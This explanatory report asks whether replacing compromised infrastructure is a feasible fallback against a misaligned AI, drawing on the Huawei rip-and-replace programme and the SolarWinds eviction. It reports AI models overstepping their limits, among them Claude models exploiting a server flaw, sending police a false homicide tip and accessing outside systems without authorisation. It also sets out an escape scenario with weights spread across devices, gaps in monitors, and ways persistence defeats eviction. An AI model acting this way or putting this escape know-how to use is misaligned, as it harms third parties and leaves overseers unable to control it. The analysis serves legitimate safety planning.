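# Is replacing compromised digital infrastructure a realistic fallback against a misaligned deployed AI?

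## What replacement would mean and when it would be considered

Replacing compromised digital infrastructure is a last resort for when an artificial intelligence (AI) system has got into the computers around it and nobody can be sure of getting it out. A computer is compromised if someone other than its owner can read, change or control it. The owners would take these computers out of service and replace both the hardware and the software. The proposal concerns AI that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and deployed, meaning it is in real use with access to real systems rather than in a closed test.

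Companies have long wiped or scrapped machines after break-ins, and the United States has paid telecom operators to remove equipment from suppliers it distrusts. Applying this method to an AI is newer, and few people have written about it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, writes that new network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but doubts that anyone would take this step unless the damage had come close to existential.

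Gruetzemacher takes the term "loss of control" from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, where it covers situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Replacement only makes sense when regaining control is costly but possible, because people must be able to unplug old machines and build new ones without the AI stopping them.

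### The layers and their owners

Digital infrastructure comes in layers, and they belong to different people. The table starts with the hardware.

| Layer | What it does | Who makes it | Who owns or runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware | Processors, memory and storage, with the built-in software that starts them up | Chip designers such as Intel and Nvidia, chip factories such as TSMC, device makers such as Dell | The buyer of the device, though the maker controls firmware updates |
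| Operating systems | Run programs and control their access to the hardware | Microsoft, Apple, Google, the companies and volunteers behind Linux | The device's owner, usually under licence |
| Identity and password systems | Decide who may log in and what they may do | Specialist suppliers such as Microsoft and Okta | Each organisation's IT department, often through an outside provider |
| Applications | Email, payroll, patient records, websites | Thousands of software companies, in-house teams and open-source projects | The organisation that uses them, or the supplier if it sells them as an online service |
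| Networks | Carry data through cables, routers and radio masts | Equipment makers such as Cisco, Ericsson and Nokia | Telecom operators between sites, each organisation within its own |
| Cloud services | Rent out computing and storage in large datacentres | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | The same companies; customers control only their data and settings |
| Industrial controllers | Small computers that open valves, trip breakers and run motors | Siemens, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and others | Utilities, factories and transport operators |

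Each layer depends on the ones beneath it. An antivirus program gets its list of files from the operating system, which reads the disk through firmware, the software stored in a device's own chips. Whoever controls the firmware can falsify that list, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't change the firmware. Identity systems create a different kind of weakness because they control access to every layer. An intruder with an administrator's password can log in without planting any code. Cloud services repeat the whole stack in someone else's data center. Industrial controllers often stay in service for decades, and a wrong command to one can burst a pipe or cut power to a district.

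Split ownership limits what anyone can do alone. A hospital could wipe its laptops this week, but it could not inspect the code in their chips, swap its telecom operator's routers or examine the physical servers that hold its patient records. A government can order more of this work, but only from companies in its jurisdiction.

### Four responses

Responders have four broad options, each harsher than the last. They differ mainly in how much responders must know about where the AI and anything it changed are now.

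The mildest option is to switch the AI off. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a paper on AI kill switches, takes the idea from industrial emergency-stop buttons. The switch halts a task in progress before any harmful action completes. An internal switch changes the AI itself, such as its instructions or model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), so only someone with privileged access can use it. An external switch doesn't need that access, but it has to elicit corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction from outside, which is hard to rely on in a misaligned system.

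Several organisations are working on better ways to stop AI systems, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the main ones. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI monitor now reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses AI to monitor AI. In tests it reported alongside an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the monitor missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run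 only with a valid licence.

Most of these ways of stopping a model work only on the operator's own systems. OpenAI, for example, can pause what runs on its own computers. Licensed chips could in principle stop a copied model on someone else's hardware, but the think tank itself says current versions would need to be made harder to circumvent, and countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip.

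According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the case for a simple off switch assumes that people identify the danger in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that stopping it creates no greater hazard. After a compromise, the second assumption is the most likely to fail. Even if the developer shuts down all its servers, a copy of the weights on a rented machine elsewhere will still run. Stolen passwords and access tokens (strings of characters that work like passwords) will still give another copy, or a criminal who finds them, access to the same systems. A back door in a software update will keep working without any AI behind it. Gruetzemacher describes a worse case, in which an AI splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once people relax their precautions. Gruetzemacher concedes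 that the restarted system might be painfully slow, but it would have information about how the first attempt failed.

Eviction goes a step further by removing the intruder while keeping most of the equipment. Responders trace every machine, account and program the intruder has touched, then cut off its access to all of them at once by resetting passwords, cancelling tokens and deleting planted code. If they did this piecemeal, the intruder could return through a foothold that was still open. Eviction works only if responders have found every foothold. Security specialists call the ability to stay in a system or return after a clean-up "persistence".

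A clean rebuild doesn't require responders to know which programs the AI altered. They wipe the machines, whether or not they have found anything on them, and reinstall everything from copies they believe the AI never touched. They do need to know when the AI got in, because a backup made after that may restore the altered software. They also need firmware that hasn't been compromised, because wiping a disk doesn't affect firmware.

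Replacement discards the old hardware as well as the software, so it can address tampering anywhere in the old machines. It assumes that the AI has not reached the factories, the chip designs or the systems manufacturers use to certify their firmware as genuine. It also assumes that the owners transfer nothing from the old machines that could reintroduce the AI, even though they will want to recover their data.

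The last three responses all take time, and meanwhile somebody has to keep the AI from acting or spreading. This is called containment, and it can succeed while the AI is still in place. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat leaves everyone in the same danger as before.

### One organisation, one sector, the whole world

Which of these responses are possible depends on how far the AI has spread. In the smallest case, a misaligned model has reached one organisation, say a company's office network and some of its cloud accounts. Everything outside still works, so the company can hire specialists, buy laptops from a supplier the AI never reached and have its telecom operator cut the connection while the work goes on.

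A larger case is a national sector, such as one country's electricity companies or hospitals. There may be hundreds of owners, many of them running the same few products, and all of them want the same equipment and specialists in the same month. In practice, the government has to decide who goes first. But clean supplies are still available abroad, as are people whose own systems are not in doubt.

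In the largest case, the AI has spread worldwide through cloud services, networks and household devices. There would be no unaffected region to supply clean machines, and the computers that run chip factories might also be compromised.

The middle case may be short-lived. Gruetzemacher, who grades incidents by how much critical infrastructure responders must restrict, expects incidents to jump abruptly from those that fit inside one datacentre to far larger ones, because an AI running in more than one place is unlikely to have stopped at two or three. This is a guess about events nobody has seen, but it is a reason to doubt that responders would get to practise on one sector before facing something worse.

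### Why the question is live in late 2026

AI models have begun to enter real systems without being asked to, and their developers have sometimes taken months to notice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the White House responded to the actions by directing AI firms to secure their systems.

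On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but did not mention forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

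Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal real-world impact, the police saw no sign of a breach, and nobody had to replace any equipment. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. This is different from an intruder establishing itself in a network.

The server case is closer to what replacement is meant for. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands. The server was therefore compromised by the definition above, although the model was only trying to finish the analysis.

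Earlier disclosures support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, after a configuration error had left the tests open to the internet. One occurred in January but was discovered only in August, because a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched some 481 million and found no others as serious. In a separate set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The models in both sets of tests ran without the safeguards that come with public releases, so the rates are weak evidence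 about ordinary use. Still, Anthropic believes the danger extends beyond tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" among the risks the company must now deal with, and Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

For replacement, the delays matter more than the harm. If the model in Philadelphia had altered a system instead of filling in a form, an organisation that keeps three months of backups would have had only about ten days of clean backups left when it found out. After a seven-month delay, it would have had none. Anthropic could search its transcripts because it or a testing partner supervised the models. If a copy ran on someone else's hardware, the developer would have no transcripts to search.

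### What would count as realistic

A fallback is realistic if people could carry it out in the conditions that would call for it. Four tests determine whether this is true of replacement.

Replacement has to be worth the money, skilled labour and scarce equipment it would take, given the damage the AI would do if the machines stayed and what a less demanding response would achieve. A company might sensibly scrap every server it owns to remove an intruder that threatens its survival, but doing so would be foolish if new passwords would have been enough.

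Replacement has to finish before containment fails. A rebuild that takes two years does not help if the AI can be kept off the network for only two weeks.

How complete the replacement must be depends on what is left behind. A forgotten printer with altered firmware may do nothing for years, but one working administrator password can let the AI undo the whole effort in an afternoon. Responders would also need a way to tell that they had finished, and an AI that stays hidden gives them very little evidence.

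Finally, society has to keep running during the replacement. Hospitals, payments, water and food distribution all depend on the machines being replaced, and so do the factories and shipping companies that would supply the new ones. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could by itself cause a supply-chain catastrophe.

It is hard to pass all four at once. Switching everything off on the same day offers the best chance of a complete replacement, but it is also the most likely to force hospitals to close. Working in stages keeps services running, but it leaves old and new machines connected for months, during which an intruder in the old machines could move into the new ones.

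## Planned replacement: removing Huawei and ZTE from telecom networks

Since 2022 the United States has paid small telecom companies to replace equipment made by two Chinese manufacturers, Huawei and ZTE, with equipment from other suppliers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, designated both as national security risks in 2020. Its programme, known as "rip and replace", is the best-documented case of a government getting distrusted equipment removed from networks still in use. Companies must report their progress every 90 days, and the FCC must report to Congress every 180 days.

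Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment has gone slowly. The FCC approved companies' applications for reimbursement in July 2022, but by 15 June 2026 they had certified only 53 of 126 projects as finished, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Some of the delay came from a shortage of money, which a government could fix quickly in an emergency. The rest came from late parts, scarce workers, permits and weather, and those delays are a better guide to how fast a fully funded replacement could go.

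### The steps and where they stalled

A company begins by listing the Huawei and ZTE equipment in its network. The law requires it to remove all such equipment that was in place on the day the company applied. Making this list is not among the main obstacles that companies report to the FCC, presumably because the maker's name is on the equipment and purchase records show where it went.

The company then estimates the cost, using either the FCC's catalogue of typical prices or its own figures with supporting documents. Some of these estimates became outdated, and companies have complained that prices have risen since they applied.

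Applications for reimbursement opened in 2021. Once the FCC approved an application, the company had a year to obtain its first payment and another year from that payment to finish the work. The FCC could grant individual extensions of up to six months, and was doing so by October 2023, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *FCC Grants Batch of Reimbursement Program Completion Deadline Extension Requests* (2023). Two of the five companies in that batch, WorldCell Solutions and Viaero Wireless, asked for more time again in 2026.

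Purchasing has caused some of the longest delays. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a 1 May order giving 27 recipients more time, describes each one's problems. Pine Telephone ordered equipment in February and April 2025, and some of it arrived only in December. In January 2026 the company began installing a central router and found that its supplier had specified a model that didn't work with the network. The right one was due at the end of May, and tuning the network would take another ten weeks.

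Viaero, which has 22 of the 126 projects, told the FCC that a crew can't start on a site until every part is there, so a few late parts can disrupt work at several sites. Gogo Business Aviation, which provides internet access to aircraft, has a harder problem because it can't run its old and new networks at the same time. It needs finished software from its supplier before it can begin flight tests, get approval from the aviation regulator and update its customers' planes, and that software was already many months late. Gogo must complete all of these steps before it can switch the whole country over at once.

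Removing equipment can be difficult because equipment in one place often depends on equipment in another. Point Broadband could not remove the Huawei routers at its own sites until it had replaced devices at the premises of 1,500 customers, who had to let its staff in. Hotwire Communications emailed, texted and phoned its customers and knocked on their doors, but still could not reach all of them.

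The old equipment then has to be destroyed. Southern Ohio Communication Services had removed and replaced everything by spring 2026 but was still waiting for its disposal contractor to quote a price for transport. A broadband provider in Utah lost track of the equipment it had removed, admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed it, and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

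The paperwork, including certification, continues for months after the physical work is done. Under the timetable in the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026), a company has ten days after its deadline to certify that it has finished, 120 days to submit its remaining bills and up to 60 more to file a final spending report. Inspectors also visit to check that the money was spent as intended and that the old equipment is gone. Stealth Communications faces a proposed $14,000 penalty for refusing to let them in. Only 12 projects had completed the whole process by June 2026. In an emergency, most of the accounting could wait, but somebody would still have to check that the suspect machines were out of use.

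### The missing money

The first cost estimate was much too low. Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022) reported that it was $1.8 billion in 2020, and that companies had applied for $5.6 billion by February 2022. The FCC accepted $4.98 billion of this as reasonable, roughly $40 million per project, although recipients range from a school district to a company with 22 projects. Congress had set aside only $1.895 billion for the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FCC had to prioritise companies with two million customers or fewer, and even they received only 39.5% of their approved costs.

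The companies still had to remove all their Huawei and ZTE equipment. In 2024 Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, told Congress that nearly 40% of them could not afford to finish, and that some might shut down all or part of their networks. Sbeglia Nin, in *FCC requests more rip-and-replace funding*, reports her warning that this could leave some rural areas with no mobile broadband. Viaero blamed its delay entirely on Congress, saying it had received 40% of what it needed and could not finish without the rest, according to PhoneArena's *Some U.S. telecom firms still have Huawei and ZTE gear*.

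Congress closed the funding gap in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025 and made the first payments from it on 8 May, which gave every small company with unfinished work a new deadline of 8 May 2026. The remaining money went to one larger company, Level 3 Communications. It covered just under 30% of the company's costs, and the company has until May 2027 to finish. The FCC had repaid the loan by September 2026 with proceeds from a radio spectrum auction that raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

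The small companies waited almost three years from the first approvals to get the money they needed. A government facing an AI that had taken over its networks would presumably find the money faster. But subtracting those three years from the total would underestimate how long replacement takes, because companies did some of the work while they were short of money, and many were also waiting for parts or permits during that time.

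### How much is finished

Certified projects rose from 13 in December 2025 to 53 in June 2026, but this increase makes the work look faster than it was. The December figure left out companies that had finished but not yet filed the form, and some that had certified earlier and then reopened their projects to spend the extra money. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025) estimated that 21% of projects had all their physical work done. By June this estimate had reached 42%, so the finished share doubled while the number of certified projects quadrupled.

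The money paid out is a worse measure of progress, because companies can submit bills for months after they finish the work. By the end of May 2026, the FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, about 30% of the accepted need.

The next count is due in mid-December 2026, but the extensions granted since May give some idea of what was left. The FCC gave four more rural companies extra time in June (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). In its May order, it had said it expected the 27 recipients to need no further extensions, but by September four of them needed a second one. The FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) moved one of these deadlines to March 2027, 22 months after full funding began. Most of the companies still working had a deadline of 8 November 2026.

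### Delays that money did not cure

By December 2025 companies no longer cited a lack of funding as an obstacle, but other problems remained. Between the December and June reports, the share of companies reporting supply problems rose from 17% to 35%, labour shortages from 9% to 15%, and weather problems from 4% to 15%. These increases do not prove that conditions got worse everywhere. Companies stop filing updates when they finish, so the ones still reporting tend to have the hardest jobs. The June figures also drew on updates filed at the end of winter.

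The May 2026 order is clearer about the delays because the FCC identified the strongest reason for each one. The last column of the table is a judgement about what would happen if a government treated the work as an emergency.

| Main cause of delay | Recipients | Example | Would emergency powers remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late equipment or software | 11 | Advantage Cellular was waiting for its last three pieces of equipment, partly because of a shortage of memory chips | No, unless these networks could jump the queue |
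| Late disposal | 2 | Pasadena's school district had a contractor running one to two months late | Yes, since unplugged equipment can sit in a warehouse |
| Permits, leases and site approvals | 7 | Union Telephone had 115 sites on government or tribal land, where a permit typically takes 15 months and some have taken 51 | Mostly, if every authority involved agreed to waive its rules |
| Weather and transport | 3 | TelAlaska depended on barges that generally run only from May to September | No, though military transport might help |
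| Access to customers' premises | 2 | Hotwire could not reach some residents | Partly, by cutting off customers who did not respond |
| Payments on hold | 2 | Flat Wireless had destroyed its Huawei equipment but could not pay to finish the new network | Yes |

For the remaining recipients, about half, neither money nor emergency powers would reliably solve the main problem. Companies have an incentive to blame their suppliers, because the law allows an extension only if the delay is not the company's fault. But the FCC does check these claims. In March 2026 it rejected two requests, including one from a Texas school district that cited a worldwide memory shortage without explaining how this had stopped the work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests*. The other applicant, WorldCell, later provided more detail and got its extension.

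Several of the supply problems come from the AI boom. Viaero was waiting for power distribution units, which datacentres and other AI infrastructure also use. WorldCell needed servers with the type of memory chip in shortest supply. NfinityLink expected to wait up to 12 months for central network equipment because datacentre builders were buying so much of it. If an AI had compromised datacentres as well as telecom networks, the owners of both would be looking for the same replacements. A government could give one small company's orders priority, but it could not do that for everyone.

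The shortage of skilled workers is harder to see in the table because the FCC listed only one cause per recipient. Viaero called the lack of qualified workers a primary source of its delay, and other companies described competing for tower crews with large carriers and government-funded broadband projects. In northern Wisconsin, Country Wireless had five towers left, all on structures whose owner allows only crews it has certified. Few certified crews were nearby, and the one it had booked withdrew. The replacement crew could not come until September 2026, after the deadline. An emergency order could free crews by canceling competing projects, which might help substantially for a single sector, but it could not get many new tower climbers trained in a few weeks.

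With full funding, the easier projects took up to about a year, and at least one of the harder ones will take nearly two. By May 2025, the companies had already had almost three years to plan, order equipment and do part of the work, so a company starting fresh under the same conditions would probably need longer. It might need much less time if it had emergency permits and first claim on parts, but the American programme has never tested that.

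### Taking equipment out is faster than restoring service

Several companies had removed all their suspect equipment long before their new networks were complete. When Nemont Telephone Cooperative asked for more time, it had finished removal and disposal but did not expect to complete the replacement until November 2026. Advantage, Velocity and Flat Wireless had also removed all their Huawei or ZTE equipment but had not yet finished their new networks.

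This matters for an emergency because disconnecting a compromised machine immediately puts it out of an intruder's reach, even if its replacement is a year off. The people who were using it may lose service in the meantime. In February 2026 a trade group, the Competitive Carriers Association, warned that the May deadline could interrupt service in rural areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline* (2026). The association had an interest in getting more time for its members, but Rosenworcel had given a similar warning about areas with only one provider. A government could probably disconnect most suspect machines in a small sector within days, but it would have to decide which services people could do without for a year or more.

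### Britain, Germany and the European Union

European governments have mostly avoided that choice by giving operators long deadlines. In July 2020 the British government ordered all Huawei equipment out of the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. It expected the restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and to delay 5G by two to three years. BT, the country's largest telecom company, put its own cost at about £500 million. Even so, the government extended the deadline for the network core, the central systems that route calls and data, from January to December 2023 after operators pointed to the pandemic and supply problems.

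In July 2024, Germany agreed with its mobile operators that they would remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026 and replace the two companies' management software in the rest of the network by the end of 2029. Many antennas will stay in place. The German approach is cheaper because it targets the parts that control the others, and a government short of time might well start there too. This approach would not be enough against an intruder that had altered the firmware in the antennas.

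In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a stricter, EU-wide rule. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove a supplier's key components after the EU listed that supplier as high-risk. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the rule before it can take effect.

These deadlines don't show how fast Europe could replace its networks. Operators replace much of their equipment every several years, so a seven-year deadline lets them combine the removal with upgrades they would have paid for anyway. The United States allowed one year from the first payment and had to keep extending the deadline, which is better evidence of the practical limits.

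### How far the comparison holds

In most respects, removing Huawei and ZTE was easier than removing an AI would be. The networks worked throughout, so engineers could phone each other, look up records and order parts online. They knew what to remove because the law defined it by manufacturer. Nobody had to show that a particular router had been used for spying, and Techdirt points out that the spying accusations against Huawei had never been proven. If an AI had broken into many brands of machine, owners couldn't identify the affected ones by manufacturer. They would have to work out which machines it had reached or treat all of them as suspect. The Utah company lost track of equipment even though it knew what it was looking for.

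The old equipment also did nothing to stop its own removal. Only one of the extension cases involved anything close to resistance, a ransomware attack by outside criminals that set NfinityLink's work back by six weeks. An AI trying to stay in a network could repeatedly attack a company's ordering systems, suppliers or delivery schedules. Companies in the American programme could also assume that equipment from an approved supplier was sound, which might not be true after a wider compromise.

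In other respects the programme was harder than an emergency replacement might be, or at least slower than necessary, because nobody was in a hurry. Washington spent years arguing over funding, and a migratory bird's nest on one tower delayed work there until at least October 2026. Many of the companies are small, with sites in places such as Alaska, where Copper Valley Wireless had to fly materials to towers by helicopter. Replacing laptops and servers in a city office doesn't require work on steel towers or permits for tribal land. The American figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for a single organisation with money and a willing supplier.

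The programme's results probably give too optimistic a picture of replacement across a whole national sector. It mainly covered companies with two million customers or fewer, and the rest of the economy kept making parts and training crews while these companies replaced their equipment. Even so, they had trouble getting cables, routers and power equipment, and the large operators would need far more of all three.

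Replacing a network with a misaligned AI in it would also require a different method, however much money was available. Most telecom companies can switch over in stages because their old equipment is merely distrusted. A company with an AI still in its old network could not risk connecting it to the new one, so it would have to build and test the new network separately and then move everyone over at once, as Gogo is doing. Gogo can at least leave its old network running until the new one is ready, which a company with an AI in its network might not be able to do.

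## Removing a hidden intruder: SolarWinds and later espionage cases

The telecom companies in the American programme could identify the equipment they had to remove by its manufacturer. A company with a spy in its network first has to work out which machines and accounts the spy controls, while the spy tries to stay hidden. Most victims then try to evict the spy because that costs much less than replacing everything, and few would need to consider replacement if eviction worked reliably.

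Efforts to remove skilled spies from compromised networks have a mixed record. After the SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in late 2020, the US government spent more than a year cleaning its networks and still could not rule out that the Russian intruders had kept some access. After the Salt Typhoon intrusions of 2024, telecom carriers said they had dealt with the Chinese hackers in their networks, but officials and senators still doubt it.

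### How the Russians got in, and who noticed

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors networks and manages the devices on them, so an Orion server often holds passwords for much of the network. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company and hid malicious code in an Orion update, which SolarWinds then delivered to customers.

The intrusion's start date is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, dated it to as early as January 2019 in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), citing SolarWinds's chief executive. GAO's later report, *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023), gives September 2019. The altered update was reaching customers by March 2020, and the first successful break-in at a federal agency came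 early that summer, according to MIT Technology Review.

The government learned of all this from private companies. The security firm FireEye discovered that it had been hacked and raised the alarm. On 11 December 2020 Microsoft told Brandon Wales, the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), that hackers were breaking into the cloud services many agencies used. The next day FireEye told CISA about the back door in Orion. By then the Russians had been inside SolarWinds for between 15 and 23 months, and inside at least one agency for about half a year.

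SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the altered update. The Russians exploited far fewer. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly one in 165 of the possible recipients. The other recipients had an unused back door, but they could not know it was unused without investigating. An AI that spread through a popular product would leave thousands of owners in the same position.

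### CISA's eviction plan

CISA is responsible for protecting civilian federal networks. On 14 May 2021, five months after the discovery, it published instructions for agencies where the Russians had gone beyond the original back door. *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* gave these agencies until 16 July, or 90 days from finding such activity. It lists what to do, but each agency has to work out how to do it.

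An agency first works out which systems the intruder could have reached. CISA treats all machines that share a trust relationship or an account with an affected Orion server as one network, so two offices that use the same administrator password count as one. Staff list every password stored or used on the server and trace which systems each one was used to access. Unless they can confirm that all of this activity was harmless, they must assume the intruder had the most powerful password on the server. They also check the settings of routers and other network devices, including settings that take effect only after a restart.

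Meanwhile the agency prepares the network by cutting the number of machines that can reach the internet, restricting connections between workstations and increasing monitoring. Laptops are especially difficult because they have to be on to receive the changes, and in 2021 many were in employees' homes. CISA suggests confining machines that come online later to a small separate network until someone has checked them.

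The agency starts removing the intruder only after this. CISA says the agency must complete every step in order, and that the work will keep the network off the internet for three to five days. CISA explains only part of the order in its guidance. The other reasons in the table follow from how the systems work.

| Step | What the agency does | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disconnects the network from the internet | The intruder can no longer watch or respond from outside |
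| 2 | Resets, twice, the master key that signs login passes | Forged passes would otherwise survive every other password change |
| 3 | Deletes the malicious programs it has found | Staff can do this while the new key spreads through the network |
| 4 | Checks the software on network devices, reinstalls it where possible and restarts them | An earlier restart could interrupt the key reset |
| 5 | Cancels any second-factor login device nobody can account for | The intruder may have registered its own |
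| 6 | Wipes and reinstalls altered machines | An altered machine could record the new passwords |
| 7 | Sets up new administrator accounts, for use only from dedicated computers | Administrators need safe machines before they handle new secrets |
| 8 | Changes passwords and keys across the network | The old ones may be in the intruder's hands |
| 9 | Separates the cloud accounts from the office network and cleans them | The Russians had used one to get into the other |
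| 10 | Restarts every computer and checks that each step is complete | Any machine that missed a step must stay disconnected |

The master key in step 2 belongs to Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who can log in on most office networks. The system gives each user a digital pass signed with this key, so anyone who steals the key can forge a pass in any user's name. Staff have to reset the key twice because the system still accepts the previous key after one reset.

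Before reconnecting, staff tell the agency's leaders what they have finished, what they have not, and how much risk they think remains. The leaders then decide whether they are confident enough to go back online. Over the next 60 days the agency tightens security on its administrators' accounts, which CISA warns will probably disrupt work, and it keeps watching for signs that the intruder is still active.

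An agency could leave its unaffected machines online if it could identify every compromised machine and account with certainty. Probably few agencies with a serious intrusion could have used this exception because, as CISA notes, an intruder with stolen passwords looks much like an ordinary employee.

### Why a partial eviction fails

In September 2020 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly warned responders against blocking an intruder and resetting passwords too early. Suppose a hacked agency deletes a malicious program on Monday, resets its administrators' passwords on Wednesday and plans to check its cloud accounts the following week. When the intruder loses a connection on Monday, it realises that someone is looking and has two days to create new accounts with the passwords it still holds. By the following week it is using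 accounts the agency doesn't know about, while the agency is still hunting for the original program. The agency also can't watch that program for clues any more, because it has deleted it.

Doing the right things in the wrong order can fail too. If employees choose new passwords on a machine the intruder still controls, the intruder gets those passwords. If the agency cleans its office network but leaves its cloud accounts for later, the intruder may be able to get back in through those accounts.

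The planning has to stay secret for the same reason, which is difficult when the intruder may be reading the email. A 2023 review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, as described by HSToday, found that CISA had no alternative communication system to use when its main network was compromised. Responders could use an isolated network, for example, to plan an eviction unobserved.

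Defenders would find a mistake harder to correct if the intruder were an AI. Human spies might not notice a badly timed password reset for hours, because they sleep and hold meetings, but an AI monitoring the network could react within seconds, in many places at once.

Disconnecting the network would also be less effective against a misaligned AI. It works against foreign spies because they send their commands from outside, but a model whose weights were on the organisation's own servers would keep running, on the same network as the defenders. Large models need powerful chips, which most offices don't have, so responders would at least know which machines to switch off first. But a small program with instructions written in advance could run almost anywhere.

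### What the clean-up took

The three to five days offline were a small part of the recovery. In early 2021 Wales told MIT Technology Review that removing the hackers and closing their entry points was the short-term task, and that full recovery would take much longer. Some agencies were rebuilding from scratch, and he said most of those would need 12 to 18 months to make sure they had the right protections.

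This was a forecast, and it included building better defences as well as removing the Russians. The little public evidence about what happened next fits it fairly well. In June 2021 CISA was still helping several agencies evict them. GAO reported in January 2022, 13 months after the discovery, that agencies had finished responding to a separate attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers but were still working on SolarWinds.

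The costs are much harder to establish. The Department of Homeland Security alone spent $93 million in the 2022 financial year on mitigating the breach, supporting recovery and reducing weaknesses, according to HSToday. Congress also gave CISA $650 million in the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021. According to The Hill's *Cyber agency says SolarWinds hack could have been deterred*, Wales said CISA was using some of this to put security tools inside agency networks rather than only at their edges. Most of that money is better counted as an upgrade than as a clean-up cost. SolarWinds told investors that the hack had cost it at least $18 million in the first three months of 2021.

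Nobody has added up a reliable total cost. In January 2021 the Washington newspaper Roll Call suggested that the clean-up might cost American government and business $100 billion, a figure that has circulated since. That same month two risk-analysis firms, BitSight and Kovrr, estimated insured losses at $90 million. Insured losses are a narrower measure, but a thousandfold gap suggests how little anyone knew. Both figures are guesses made before the White House published its count of victims. Divided among the roughly 110 organisations that the Russians exploited, $100 billion would be more than $900 million each, which is hard to believe when a whole federal department spent about a tenth of that in a year. The higher figure makes sense only if thousands of companies that merely received the update had also rebuilt their networks.

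Responding to this one intrusion, which reached nine agencies, strained the supply of skilled people more than the budget. CISA typically paid half of what industry did, its staff burned out and left, and hiring a specialist could take 6 to 12 months. The response also drew resources away from everyday protection. HSToday reported that Homeland Security's inspector general rated the department's own security programme "not effective" for the 2021 financial year, after the department had diverted resources to SolarWinds.

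### Why nobody could prove the Russians had gone

GAO's 2022 review found that CISA's work had given "a degree of confidence" that the Russians were out, but that they might still have undiscovered access to agencies' and companies' networks (quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response*, 2022). The main reason for doubt, also quoted there, was that agencies lacked the records to check. Six agencies said they could not generate and keep enough data to work out what had happened on their networks. Some kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none.

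Those periods were too short for this intrusion. An agency with 180 days of logs when CISA learned of the back door could look back to mid-June 2020, roughly when the first federal break-in happened and three months after the altered update began to spread. An agency with 90 days of logs could look back only to mid-September. If the Russians had created a spare account in July and not used it, that agency would have had no record of it being created.

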